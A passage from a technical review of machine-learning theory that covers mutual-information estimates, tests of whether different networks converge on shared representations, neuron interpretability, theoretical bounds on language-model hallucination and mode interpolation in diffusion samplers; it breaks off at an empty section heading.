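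Mutual information is also difficult to measure. For a batch of $N$ matched pairs, the loss $L$ in the caption example gives a lower bound of $\ln N-L$ on the information that images and captions share. Since the loss can't fall below zero, this bound can't exceed $\ln N$. With 1,024 pairs, the limit is 10 bits, even if images and captions share more. Another estimator, SMILE, limits the influence of extreme values, which makes its estimates steadier but more biased.

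These difficulties matter for a long dispute over whether networks trained without a compression penalty still discard information about their inputs during training. Abdelaleem and colleagues point out that if a representation is a smooth, fixed function of the input, the mutual information between the two is nominally infinite. To get a finite number, a researcher has to round the activations or add noise. For example, an activation spread evenly between 0 and 1 carries 6.6 bits when rounded to two decimal places and 10 bits when rounded to three. If training shrank its range to between 0 and 0.1, the two-decimal figure would fall to 3.3 bits. That would look like compression, even though multiplying the activation by ten before rounding would recover its original value.

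### Whether the tables predict failures

Both groups compare their classification to the periodic table. Mendeleev used the gaps in his table to predict the properties of undiscovered elements. Researchers can use a gap in the I-Con table to find a loss that nobody has tried, but not to predict how well a network trained on it will perform. Alshammari and colleagues say that no single choice of $p$ is right for every problem, and they had to run experiments to find which changes helped.

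SciTechDaily reports that developers could use the bottleneck framework to anticipate when a method might fail, and the digit experiment offers some support. DVIB had to predict the rotated digit from the noisy one, which contains no information about the rotation. With a linear classifier, it scored 90.4%, slightly below the score for raw pixels. Abdelaleem and colleagues conclude that methods work better when their diagrams match the structure of the data. They knew that structure because they had made the pairs themselves, but nobody has a comparable diagram for a large collection of web photographs and captions.

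A loss can still imply a specific failure if we know something about the data. If the other two captions in the earlier example describe a dog and a bowl of soup, the network can pick the right one by detecting a cube, without recording which object is on top. Recording this would help if one of the wrong captions read "a blue ball on a red cube". So a network trained to match captions should confuse positions less often as such captions become more common among the wrong answers.

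A theory of losses should make predictions like this, and developers could test this prediction by changing only the captions. Both papers' experiments measured classification accuracy instead. Neither paper's table includes image diffusion or agents, and a theory of losses can't explain errors that come from the sampling procedure. Whether separately trained networks keep the same information is a further question.

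### Testing a broader framework

Caraffa (2026), in *Dissipative Learning*, makes a much wider claim. He compares a network in training to a convection cell, a pattern in heated fluid that lasts only while energy flows through it. Data flows into the network, and regularisation, such as weight decay, removes information and prevents overfitting. He treats attention and diffusion models as special cases of his approach, which he relates to the free energy principle from neuroscience.

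In his framework, a belief has a position, a precision, a phase and a coherence. A single loss is meant to cover many methods:

$$L=d_F^2(\theta,\theta^*)+\lambda L_{\text{data}}$$

Here $d_F$ is the Fisher–Rao distance between the current belief $\theta$ and a reference belief $\theta^*$. This distance depends on how certain the beliefs are. Moving the centre of a bell curve by 0.1 covers a distance of 0.1 if the curve's standard deviation is 1, but a distance of 1 if the standard deviation is 0.1. Caraffa argues that penalising this distance is the best possible form of regularisation given three assumptions, one of which is that learning proceeds slowly enough to stay close to equilibrium.

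Caraffa says he is not claiming that real training meets that condition, and he offers no benchmarks or performance predictions. The physical energy needed to erase information doesn't constrain training in practice, since he puts the minimum at about $10^{-12}$ joules per step and calls it negligible.

Attention or diffusion should be called a special case of a general theory only if its equations follow from that theory's equations. Caraffa describes adding noise as losing precision and denoising as regaining it. This is a reasonable description of diffusion, but it would count as a derivation only if it yielded the denoising loss, including the weight given to each noise level, without assuming that loss.

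The claim about regularisation is easier to test. Developers could train a language model and an image diffusion model, each once with ordinary weight decay and once with the Fisher–Rao penalty, tuning the two penalties equally well. If the new penalty didn't help, Caraffa's theorem could still be true under its assumptions, but developers would have little use for it unless he could specify how slow training must be for the benefit to appear.

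Caraffa also proposes multiplying precision by coherence and treating unlimited growth in the resulting index as a warning of overfitting. Researchers could set a threshold for the index using language models, then check whether it gives early warning in diffusion models. If each kind of model needed its own threshold, developers might learn little from the index that they couldn't learn from the loss on new data.

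## Whether different networks learn the same representation

A network needs certain information about its input to reach a low loss, but many different patterns of activation could hold that information, so separately trained networks could differ inside. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks' internal representations are growing more alike, even when one network learns from photographs and another from text. If so, a theory of what networks learn could describe a single representation for several kinds of system. Four papers tested the idea in 2026, and most of the results narrow it.

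### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues predict that as networks grow and train on more data, they will converge on a shared statistical model of the events behind that data. They compare photographs and sentences about the same events to the shadows in Plato's allegory, where prisoners in a cave see only the shadows of objects outside. They give three reasons to expect this convergence.

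The first pressure towards a shared representation is the number of tasks. A network that only has to tell cubes from balls can do so by detecting corners, but fewer representations will work if it must also report colour, size and position. The second is network size, because a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. A larger network could also fit the same data in more ways, but the third pressure, the bias towards simple solutions that Goldblum and colleagues measured, favours the simpler ones.

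Huh and colleagues also prove convergence in an idealised world. They consider a contrastive learner, such as SimCLR, which learns to distinguish things that occur together from random pairs. At its best, the inner product of two of its representations equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information:

$$K(a,b)=\ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Suppose cubes appear in 20% of scenes, balls in 20%, and both together in 10%. If they appeared independently, they would occur together in only 4% of scenes, so their pointwise mutual information is $\ln(0.10/0.04)\approx0.92$. A network trained on photographs of these scenes would learn this value, and so would one trained on complete descriptions of them. The two networks would give cubes and balls the same relative similarity without sharing any data.

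The proof assumes that every event has exactly one picture and one description, and that each identifies the event. Real captions leave things out, and some sentences have no picture at all. Huh and colleagues give the example "I believe in the freedom of speech", and suggest that a more careful version of the hypothesis would limit agreement to the information the two kinds of input share. In a preliminary test, the representations of more detailed captions did agree better with those of the images.

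### Counting shared neighbours

Two networks' activations can differ in length and meaning, so researchers usually compare how each network relates the same items to one another. The mutual nearest-neighbour score counts how often an item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks. Suppose a vision network processes five photographs and a language network processes their captions. We find the most similar other photograph for each photograph and the most similar other caption for each caption, then count how often the two match.

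| Item | Nearest by photograph | Nearest by caption | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | Red ball | Blue cube | No |
| Blue cube | Red cube | Red cube | Yes |
| Red ball | Red cube | Red cube | Yes |
| Dog | Cat | Cat | Yes |
| Cat | Dog | Dog | Yes |

Four of the five match, so the score is 0.8. Random choices would match one time in four. With $k$ neighbours per item instead of one, the score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

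$$s=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, with $k=10$. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. But the highest score was only 0.16, which means that even the best-matched pair of models shared an average of just 1.6 of ten neighbours. Chance would give a score of about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain.

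In a comparison of 78 vision models, too, the models that solved more of a set of standard tasks had representations more like one another's than the weaker models did.

Other evidence comes from stitching, in which researchers connect part of one network to part of another. A single linear map from a vision model to a language model was enough to produce good captions and answers about images. The adapters in late-fusion multimodal systems work on the same principle. Stitching shows a weaker kind of agreement than shared neighbours do, because a linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others. If it shrinks the direction for colour, the red cube's nearest neighbour may change from the red ball to the blue cube.

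### Similarity that comes from size

Part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that two common practices give larger networks higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated.

One problem is that wider networks can score as more similar even when their representations are unrelated. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), another popular measure, compares all the pairwise similarities in two networks and gives 1 for a perfect match. For two unrelated representations made of $d$ independent random numbers per item, the CKA score on $n$ items is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 items, that is 0.09 for $d = 100$ and 0.49 for $d = 1{,}000$. Real activations are less random, but width still inflates the score. The neighbour score has a chance level of $k/(n-1)$, which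 does not depend on width.

The other problem is that greater depth can inflate the similarity score. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores will tend to be higher than the highest of 144.

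Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions so that each photograph has the wrong one, then repeating the whole search over layers. They do this many times to see what scores arise by chance, and set $c$ to a high percentile of those scores. If the original score is $s$, the calibrated score is $(s-c)/(1-c)$, or zero if $s$ is below $c$. For example, if $c$ is 0.50, a CKA of 0.55 falls to 0.10.

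After calibration, CKA and similar global measures largely stop showing greater agreement among larger models. Larger models still agree more on which inputs are neighbours, although the distances between those neighbours don't show the same agreement. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other.

### Which items are related, and how closely

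The two measures in this comparison differ in two ways. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses numerical similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences by using a global measure that also ignores exact distances.

The measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. For the five items, the tree has four links. Both networks would link the red cube to the red ball, the red cube to the blue cube, and the dog to the cat. The fourth link has to join the toys to the animals. If it runs from the ball to the dog in one network and from the blue cube to the cat in the other, the trees share three of their four links, so the score is 0.75.

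You et al. calibrated this score as Gröger et al. did and found that, like the neighbour score, it generally rises with model size. They conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. However, the "local" and "global" measures overlap, because a minimum spanning tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour (apart from ties), and these links make up at least half the tree. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that distant groups connect in the same way across networks.

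To add distances, You and colleagues give each shared link a weight:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\ln d_1-\ln d_2|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the link's rescaled lengths in the two networks, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. Agreement weakened as the test became stricter, and the advantage of larger models gradually disappeared for both measures. The same pattern appeared with another way of measuring distance and in comparisons of video with text.

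Some of this follows from how strict the settings are. If two lengths differ by 1%, the weight is 0.99 at the loosest setting ($\tau=1$), 0.37 at the middle one ($\tau=0.01$) and practically zero at the strictest ($\tau=0.0001$). Few people would expect a vision model and a language model to agree to within a hundredth of a percent. The results at the looser settings are more informative and consistent with what Gröger and colleagues found for local distances.

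### Agreement in a collection of 15 million

In a collection of 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. If the collection has only two cars, a vision model and a language model will both pair them, even if the models represent cars differently. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the original 1,024 images and captions as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. With a million items, the two models may find different good matches for the same car. The vision model may pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

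With ten neighbours, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 in a collection of 15 million items. With one neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The largest collection came from a different source, which could explain some of the fall, but the scores had already dropped sharply with a million items from Wikipedia. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept their scores as the collection grew, so large collections don't always produce low scores.

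Cross-modal agreement also remained stable when Koepke and colleagues raised the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, or 150,000 out of 15 million items. Two lists that long can overlap because both contain mostly cars, even if the models order the cars differently. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. Stronger language models and richer captions didn't close this gap.

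The ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1%, so the "local" agreement that remained after calibration may be agreement about broad categories. The same objection would apply to a spanning tree built from a small collection.

A score of 0.008 is still far above chance in such a large collection, so a defender of the hypothesis could argue that the representations do partly agree. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. They also reran the original comparison with newer language models and found that the upward trend levels off, which is evidence against the idea that representations will fully converge as models improve.

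The evidence still supports a modest version of the hypothesis, that capable image and text models agree well above chance on which things belong together, mostly at the level of broad categories. There is little evidence that they agree on exact distances between items or on fine distinctions within a category, and it is uncertain whether better models will agree more.

### High similarity before training

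Language models may also score as similar simply because they receive the same text and nearly all are transformers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. As a baseline, it also tested the 14 models with up to 14 billion weights after replacing their weights with random ones. The untrained models had an average CKA similarity of 0.864, compared with only 0.612 for the trained ones.

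These representations have more than a thousand numbers per item and the test had only 800 items, so chance similarity probably inflates both figures. The neighbour score is much less affected by this, and it is also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). The size of the difference is less certain. Elsewhere in the paper, trained models have a CKA of 0.830 on easy problems and 0.897 on hard ones, and the main text doesn't explain why the overall figure is so much lower.

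Usama and Chang attribute the high baseline to architecture, and infinite-width theorems suggest a possible explanation. In a very wide network with random weights, the similarity between two inputs is close to a value set by the architecture, not by the particular weights. Two such networks with the same architecture would therefore represent the same sentences as similar before training. Training then changes the weights, and differences in data and training recipe can make the models' representations diverge.

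This means that a high similarity between two language models is poor evidence that they learned the same thing, unless someone has compared it with the similarity of their untrained versions. It doesn't refute the claim about images and text, because a photograph and its caption share no pixels or words that an untrained network could pass along.

### Diffusion models that draw the same picture

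Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that diffusion models with different architectures, trained on the same data, produced nearly identical images when they started from the same noise. This is convergence in outputs rather than in representations.

This is partly because the correct score depends only on the data and the way noise is added. With a deterministic sampler, a U-Net and a transformer that had both learned that score would turn the same noise into the same picture, even if their internal activations were completely different.

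The networks' agreement on new pictures is harder to explain. Since a perfect solution would only reproduce training examples, both networks must have departed from it in nearly the same way. With enough data, both may have approximated the score for the wider population of images that the training set came from. Or they may share a bias, such as a preference for simple functions, that leads them to fill the gaps between training examples similarly. Both explanations could be true, and we would expect the second if the simplicity bias works across architectures.

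A shared mistake would be more interesting for a common theory. If a U-Net and a transformer turned the same noise into the same six-fingered hand, the extra finger would be unlikely to come from an accident of one training run. Researchers could then look for its cause in the data, the objective or a bias common to both networks, and the theory could leave out most architectural details.

### Whether single neurons have one job

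Similarity measures such as CKA compare whole patterns of activation, so they can't show whether individual neurons match. Suppose one network has a neuron for cubes and another for balls. A cube produces the activations $(1,0)$ and a ball produces $(0,1)$. In a second network, a cube produces $(0.71,0.71)$ and a ball produces $(-0.71,0.71)$. The similarities between the items are the same in both networks, up to rounding, so CKA gives the two networks a perfect similarity score. But each neuron in the second network responds to both shapes.

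A 2023 study cited by Huh and colleagues found "Rosetta Neurons", which respond to the same visual patterns in several separately trained vision models. But researchers have generally been pessimistic about interpreting single neurons, because many seem to respond to unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this in an essay published on 15 October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 he helped present it as a mixture of unrelated concepts, but he now thinks it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes lower its activation. According to HeadTopics'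 *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is their common feature.

Cammarata's figures for language models are estimates from small or preliminary audits. For Qwen3-32B, he examined neuron poles, the positive and negative directions in which a neuron's activation can move. In the essay, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *I Can See Everything*, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. For GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In 2023, he had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's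 neurons.

With a sample of 500, random error is only about four percentage points either way. The result depends much more on what counts as one main meaning. Cammarata argues that a neuron acquires related meanings as it generalises. One neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He counts this as one branching meaning, but a stricter judge could count at least two. For this reason, thezvi warns against treating the change from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. The two figures also come from different models.

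Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made a similar objection. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. He called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it, because a neuron that looks harmless could have a different role in combination with others.

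Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and its technical companion paper has not yet appeared. One useful test would be to write down each neuron's proposed meaning and have someone else use it to predict how the neuron responds to new inputs. The V-shape account, at least, can be tested this way, because it predicts that the neuron will respond to the corner of a pool table but not to a snail's shell.

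If he is right, superposition could still help explain scaling laws. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers, and they all add their outputs to a shared vector of 1,600 numbers. Those outputs must overlap even if every neuron has a single meaning. Readable neurons also wouldn't show that networks converge. The audit figures describe each model separately, and two models could both have neurons with clear meanings but represent different concepts.

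### Similar representations and different answers

Usama and Chang conclude that models encode their inputs similarly but produce answers differently. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The contrast may be less sharp than this, because a separate analysis in the same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers.

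Models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong than on problems that most got right, except in mathematics, where the pattern reversed. Pairs of models that gave different answers had a higher CKA (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). Usama and Chang suggest that on hard problems attention spreads more evenly over the input, which makes different models' activations look alike. If so, some of the similarity comes from the models' difficulty with the problems rather than from a shared model of reality.

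Shared information may also have little effect on behaviour. A classifier trained on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly was 66% accurate when applied to other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When Usama and Chang removed the relevant directions from the activations, 1.5% of answers changed, or 5.5% in a larger set of problems.

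Networks can also compute the same function without sharing the same representation. For example, two diffusion models that have learned the same score can produce the same image with different internal activations. Usama and Chang cite a mathematical proof that, for a simple class of networks, similarity of representations and similarity of function can be entirely separate.

Huh and colleagues infer from their hypothesis that larger models should hallucinate less if they converge on an accurate model of reality, provided that the training data are rich and varied enough. But hallucination also depends on how readily a model declines to answer, as with Llama and Gemma on *KGHaluBench*. Two models with a shared representation might both encode that a name is unfamiliar, but the representation wouldn't determine whether either of them answers anyway. Similarly, two agents could agree on everything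 a web page contains and still differ in whether they obey an instruction hidden in it.

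## Predicting errors from the training objective

Knowing what a network represents isn't enough to predict its errors, so several researchers have started from the training objective and asked which errors a model should make even when training goes well. Their results range from a lower limit on false statements, which applies to almost any model that learns a probability distribution, to a formula that predicts individual images for one narrow class of networks.

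### Generating statements and recognising them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest result. It proves that a well-trained base model, meaning one that has had no instruction tuning or other later training, should produce some false statements even if every statement in its training data is true.

Their proof turns the model into a classifier. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. Half the items in a test come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and the other half are random picks from $E$. We label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, and otherwise we label it an error. If $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of wrong labels, the share of errors in the model's own output is at least

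$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

A label can be wrong in two ways, and each implies errors in the output. If an error is labeled "valid", the model produces it with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice its share of the test. The other mistake occurs when a valid statement falls below this threshold. Suppose such statements make up 30% of the training text. A calibrated model also gives 30% of its probability to statements below the threshold. The valid ones can take up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's total probability, since each gets at most $1/|E|$, so the rest of the 30% must go to errors.

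For example, suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. Each date's probability is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the true date gets the wrong label, and half the test items are misclassified. The model is calibrated by this measure, so $\delta$ is zero, and the formula gives a minimum error rate of $1-1/364$, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is also 99.7%.

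Calibration matters because a model can avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything. If the training text contains answers, that model is badly calibrated, so $\delta$ is large and the lower bound on its error rate disappears. Kalai and colleagues argue that training on next-token loss keeps $\delta$ small. If $\delta$ were large, scaling the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold up or down would reduce the loss, and training would tend to make that change.

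### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues apply the formula to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The connection comes from a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many items appear only once in a sample, many others probably do not appear at all. In the birthday example, a model could memorise every birthday that appears once and still make errors when it has to guess about people it never encountered. The number of birthdays that appear once indicates how common such people are.

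The percentage is a share of mentions, not people. Suppose a data set has 1,000 mentions of birthdays, with 200 people mentioned once and 40 people mentioned 20 times each. The percentage is 20%, even though 200 of the 240 people appear only once.

The full theorem also subtracts correction terms, and they are large for small data sets:

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ s-\frac{2}{\min|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

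Here $s$ is the share of facts that appear once, $\min|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and $N$ is the number of training examples. If $s$ is 20%, the floor for a calibrated model is about 18% with a hundred million examples and about 8% with a million. With ten thousand, the formula gives no floor. Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient algorithm whose error rate is close to $s$, so the floor cannot be raised much.

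The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors and that users ask questions with the same frequencies as in those data. It also assumes that each question has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way and is drawn at random, independently of the other answers. Most of these assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in reality, which is appropriate for a lower limit on errors. But drawing answers at random makes the task harder, because it leaves no patterns from which the model could infer them. That may be realistic for birthdays, but a person's Finnish name helps predict their birthplace.

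### Objections to the bound

Kalai and colleagues claim that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They note that a program could avoid it by looking up answers to a fixed list of questions and declining all others. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that models can abstain when uncertain. Later training can therefore remove these errors if it makes the model less calibrated in the right way.

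Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because of how developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, illustrates this with two OpenAI models and 4,326 factual questions. The model o4-mini ranked higher on accuracy, with 20.6% of answers right against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But it got 76.8% wrong, almost four times GPT-5-mini's 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of the questions.

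With both models instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's. The two models therefore had about the same amount of knowledge but differed in how readily they answered, as Llama and Gemma did on *KGHaluBench*. The theorem about base models does not predict that difference.

A more technical objection concerns calibration. Within the framework of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala on which this work builds, giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination, though the paper could suggest that it is. Das and Srivastava (2026) show this in *Innovation*. Hallucination depends on the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. If all the training statements are true, any false statement must be new, so hallucination requires innovation.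 If only one in a thousand of the unseen statements is true and nothing indicates which, a model that makes new statements will almost always be wrong, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data cannot remove hallucination while the model continues to make new statements.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model that has learned arithmetic can correctly add two numbers that never appeared together in training, but the framework doesn't account for this. Das and Srivastava note that the framework has no semantic notion of truth. For a model trained on Wikipedia, it counts anything Wikipedia could contain as a fact. The result is therefore more convincing for facts such as birthdays than for reasoning.

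Invented references are harder for the theory to explain. Authors advertise their papers, so most titles appear many times on the web, and few should count as facts that appear once. Yet language models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues reply in the *Nature* version that a lower limit allows for extra errors, and that these may occur because a network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The reply is correct, but it means that a high error rate can never count against the lower limit. The theory's predictions about which facts a base model will get wrong could more easily be proved false. Models rarely make mistakes about national capitals, which fits the theory, and Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by other researchers that largely support the link between errors and facts that appear once.

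### Whether the bound applies to diffusion

Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis does not depend on transformers or next-word prediction and applies to density estimation in general, which means learning the probability distribution behind some data, which can include images. The inequality holds for any distribution over a finite set of outputs, whether or not the model produces words from left to right. A diffusion model with its sampler defines such a distribution.

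The inequality gives a useful number only if $\delta$ and $|V|/|E|$ are small, and this is less certain for diffusion. Masked diffusion language models come close to meeting the conditions because they also learn probabilities for words, but their loss is only an upper bound on the next-token loss, and filling in several words at once can distort the result. In the example of "New York" and "Los Angeles", there are as many valid answers as invalid mixtures, so $|V|/|E|$ is 1 and the floor is zero, even though half the answers are wrong. The bound excludes errors that come entirely from the sampler. Still, diffusion gives a model no information about a birthday it never saw, and the diffusion models that Guo and Tan tested invented facts at least as often as their autoregressive counterparts.

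The argument about small $\delta$ would need replacing for image generators, because they minimise the squared error in an estimate of noise. Someone would also have to count the plausible but impossible pictures. Even then, the theorem about rare facts would not explain a sixth finger. The face of someone who appears in only one photograph is an arbitrary fact, and a generator asked to draw it might well invent one. But nearly every photograph of a hand shows the same number of fingers, and Kalai and colleagues expect models to learn patterns repeated this often, as they do grammar. Their theory therefore has to attribute the sixth finger to a network that represents hands badly, but it does not describe what is wrong with the representation.

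### Probable and improbable answers

The training objective should also affect accuracy on problems that a model could work out. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues argued that a model trained to predict text should do better when the task is common, when the input is probable text and when the correct answer is probable text. They predicted that the answer's probability would matter even in deterministic tasks, where it ought to be irrelevant.

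"Embers of Autoregression" reports tests of language models on eleven tasks, including a cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so "cube" becomes "phor". GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule. If a network is unsure how to read its input, it does best to weigh the evidence against how common each answer is:

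$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{answer})\,P(\text{answer})$$

Suppose the coded letters are three times as likely if the message is an odd sentence than if it is an ordinary one, but the ordinary sentence is ten times as common in text. The ordinary sentence then has a probability of 10/13, or 77%. Favouring common sentences in this way helps a model predict web text but makes it worse at decoding.

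GPT-4 is now an old model, and the size of the effect in 2023 is weak evidence about current ones. Models trained to reason write out intermediate steps before answering, which reduces the uncertainty that lets the prior influence the answer. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It was much better at such tasks but still more accurate when the answer was probable.

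Kalai and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered two or three each time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. Both models receive the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than as individual letters, and writing the letters out solves this problem. The same method should work for a cipher.

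Reasoning helps much less when a model lacks the facts. In February 2026, the team behind the *Nature* version gave the 4,326 questions to four reasoning models from 2025, without web search: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their scores imply that 28% to 47% of all answers were wrong. Having each model answer twice and decline whenever its answers disagreed cut the errors to 9% to 20%, but also lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points.

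The probability effect might extend to the other kinds of system. It should appear in diffusion language models, which also learn how common each word is in context, and giving them the cipher would test this. It may also explain why an image generator asked for a red cube on a blue ball is more likely to swap the objects' positions than to make the cube green. A cube balanced on a ball tends to fall off, so training pictures probably show the ball on top more often. A generator that doesn't reliably interpret "on" should therefore tend to put the ball on top, whereas nothing similar favours a green cube. This extrapolates from experiments on text, but it predicts that generators should get "a ball on a cube" right more often than "a cube on a ball".

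### Pictures that fall between two peaks

Diffusion models also produce outputs that are rare because nothing like them exists in the data. The simplest case has two peaks. Suppose every data point is either −1 or 1, equally often, and the network receives $x$, a data point plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The best possible estimate of the clean value is

$$\hat x_0=\tanh\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

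With $\sigma=0.1$ and $x=0.05$, this is 0.9999, and with $x=-0.05$ it is −0.9999. The ideal estimate changes from one peak to the other within a tiny interval. A trained network tends to learn a smoother curve, so near the middle it might return a value close to zero. If so, the sampler leaves the point near the middle and produces a value that never occurs in the data.

This failure is called mode interpolation, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. The picture with a triangle beside a pentagon is an example. Triaridis and colleagues credit the explanation to Aithal and colleagues (2024), who found in a simple test that the failure disappeared when the sampler used the exact score instead of a learned one.

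Triaridis and colleagues then tested the explanation by intervening during sampling. At each step, their method identifies the most likely class for the unfinished picture and pushes the picture towards it, which makes the smooth curve steeper. This removed 74% of the mixed-shape errors and 45% of the malformed hands. Pushing towards a class fixed in advance removed only 11% and 18%, respectively. The theory explains how a sampler can end up between peaks, but not which of the resulting pictures are errors. The method depends on a person to decide that, because many intermediate pictures are fine. A skin tone between two others is normal, for example, whereas a hand between a left and a right one may have two thumbs.

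### Why DDIM gets stuck more often than DDPM

The sampler also affects how often this happens. In *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied a random sampler, DDPM, and a deterministic one, DDIM, on mixtures of well-separated bell curves. They prove that a DDIM sample first approaches the line between the two nearest peaks and then moves along it. A sample exactly at the midpoint stays there. A sample slightly to one side moves away, but slowly at first, because the push is proportional to its distance from the midpoint.

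Suppose that a sample's distance from the midpoint between two peaks doubles with every step, nine steps remain, and each peak is one unit from the midpoint. A sample that starts 0.002 from the midpoint will end at about 1.02, near a peak. One that starts at 0.0002 will end at about 0.1, still between the peaks. DDPM's random noise usually pushes a sample away from the midpoint before the last step.

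The researchers drew 100,000 samples from a network trained on a grid of 25 peaks, and DDIM produced many more interpolations than DDPM with the same weights. They also started samples on the lines between peaks with nine DDIM steps left. Samples within a certain distance of the midpoint got stuck under DDIM, but DDPM freed many of them. Adding a few DDPM steps to DDIM also helped. DDIM often takes fewer steps than DDPM, but that did not cause the gap, which remained when DDIM took more.

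Ashiq and colleagues present their mechanism as a correction to the smoothness explanation, because their main proofs assume an exact score. But with an exact score and infinitely small steps, the two samplers share one distribution, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote, so they must produce interpolations at the same overall rate, which is close to zero when the peaks are well separated. The proofs show what happens to a sample that is already near the midpoint late in the process. Explaining why DDIM ends there more often overall also requires an imperfect network or some other approximation, and the smoothness of the learned score is an obvious candidate. The two explanations are more compatible than the paper suggests, with the network's error bringing samples to the ridge and the sampler determining how many stay there.

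### Correct letters in impossible words

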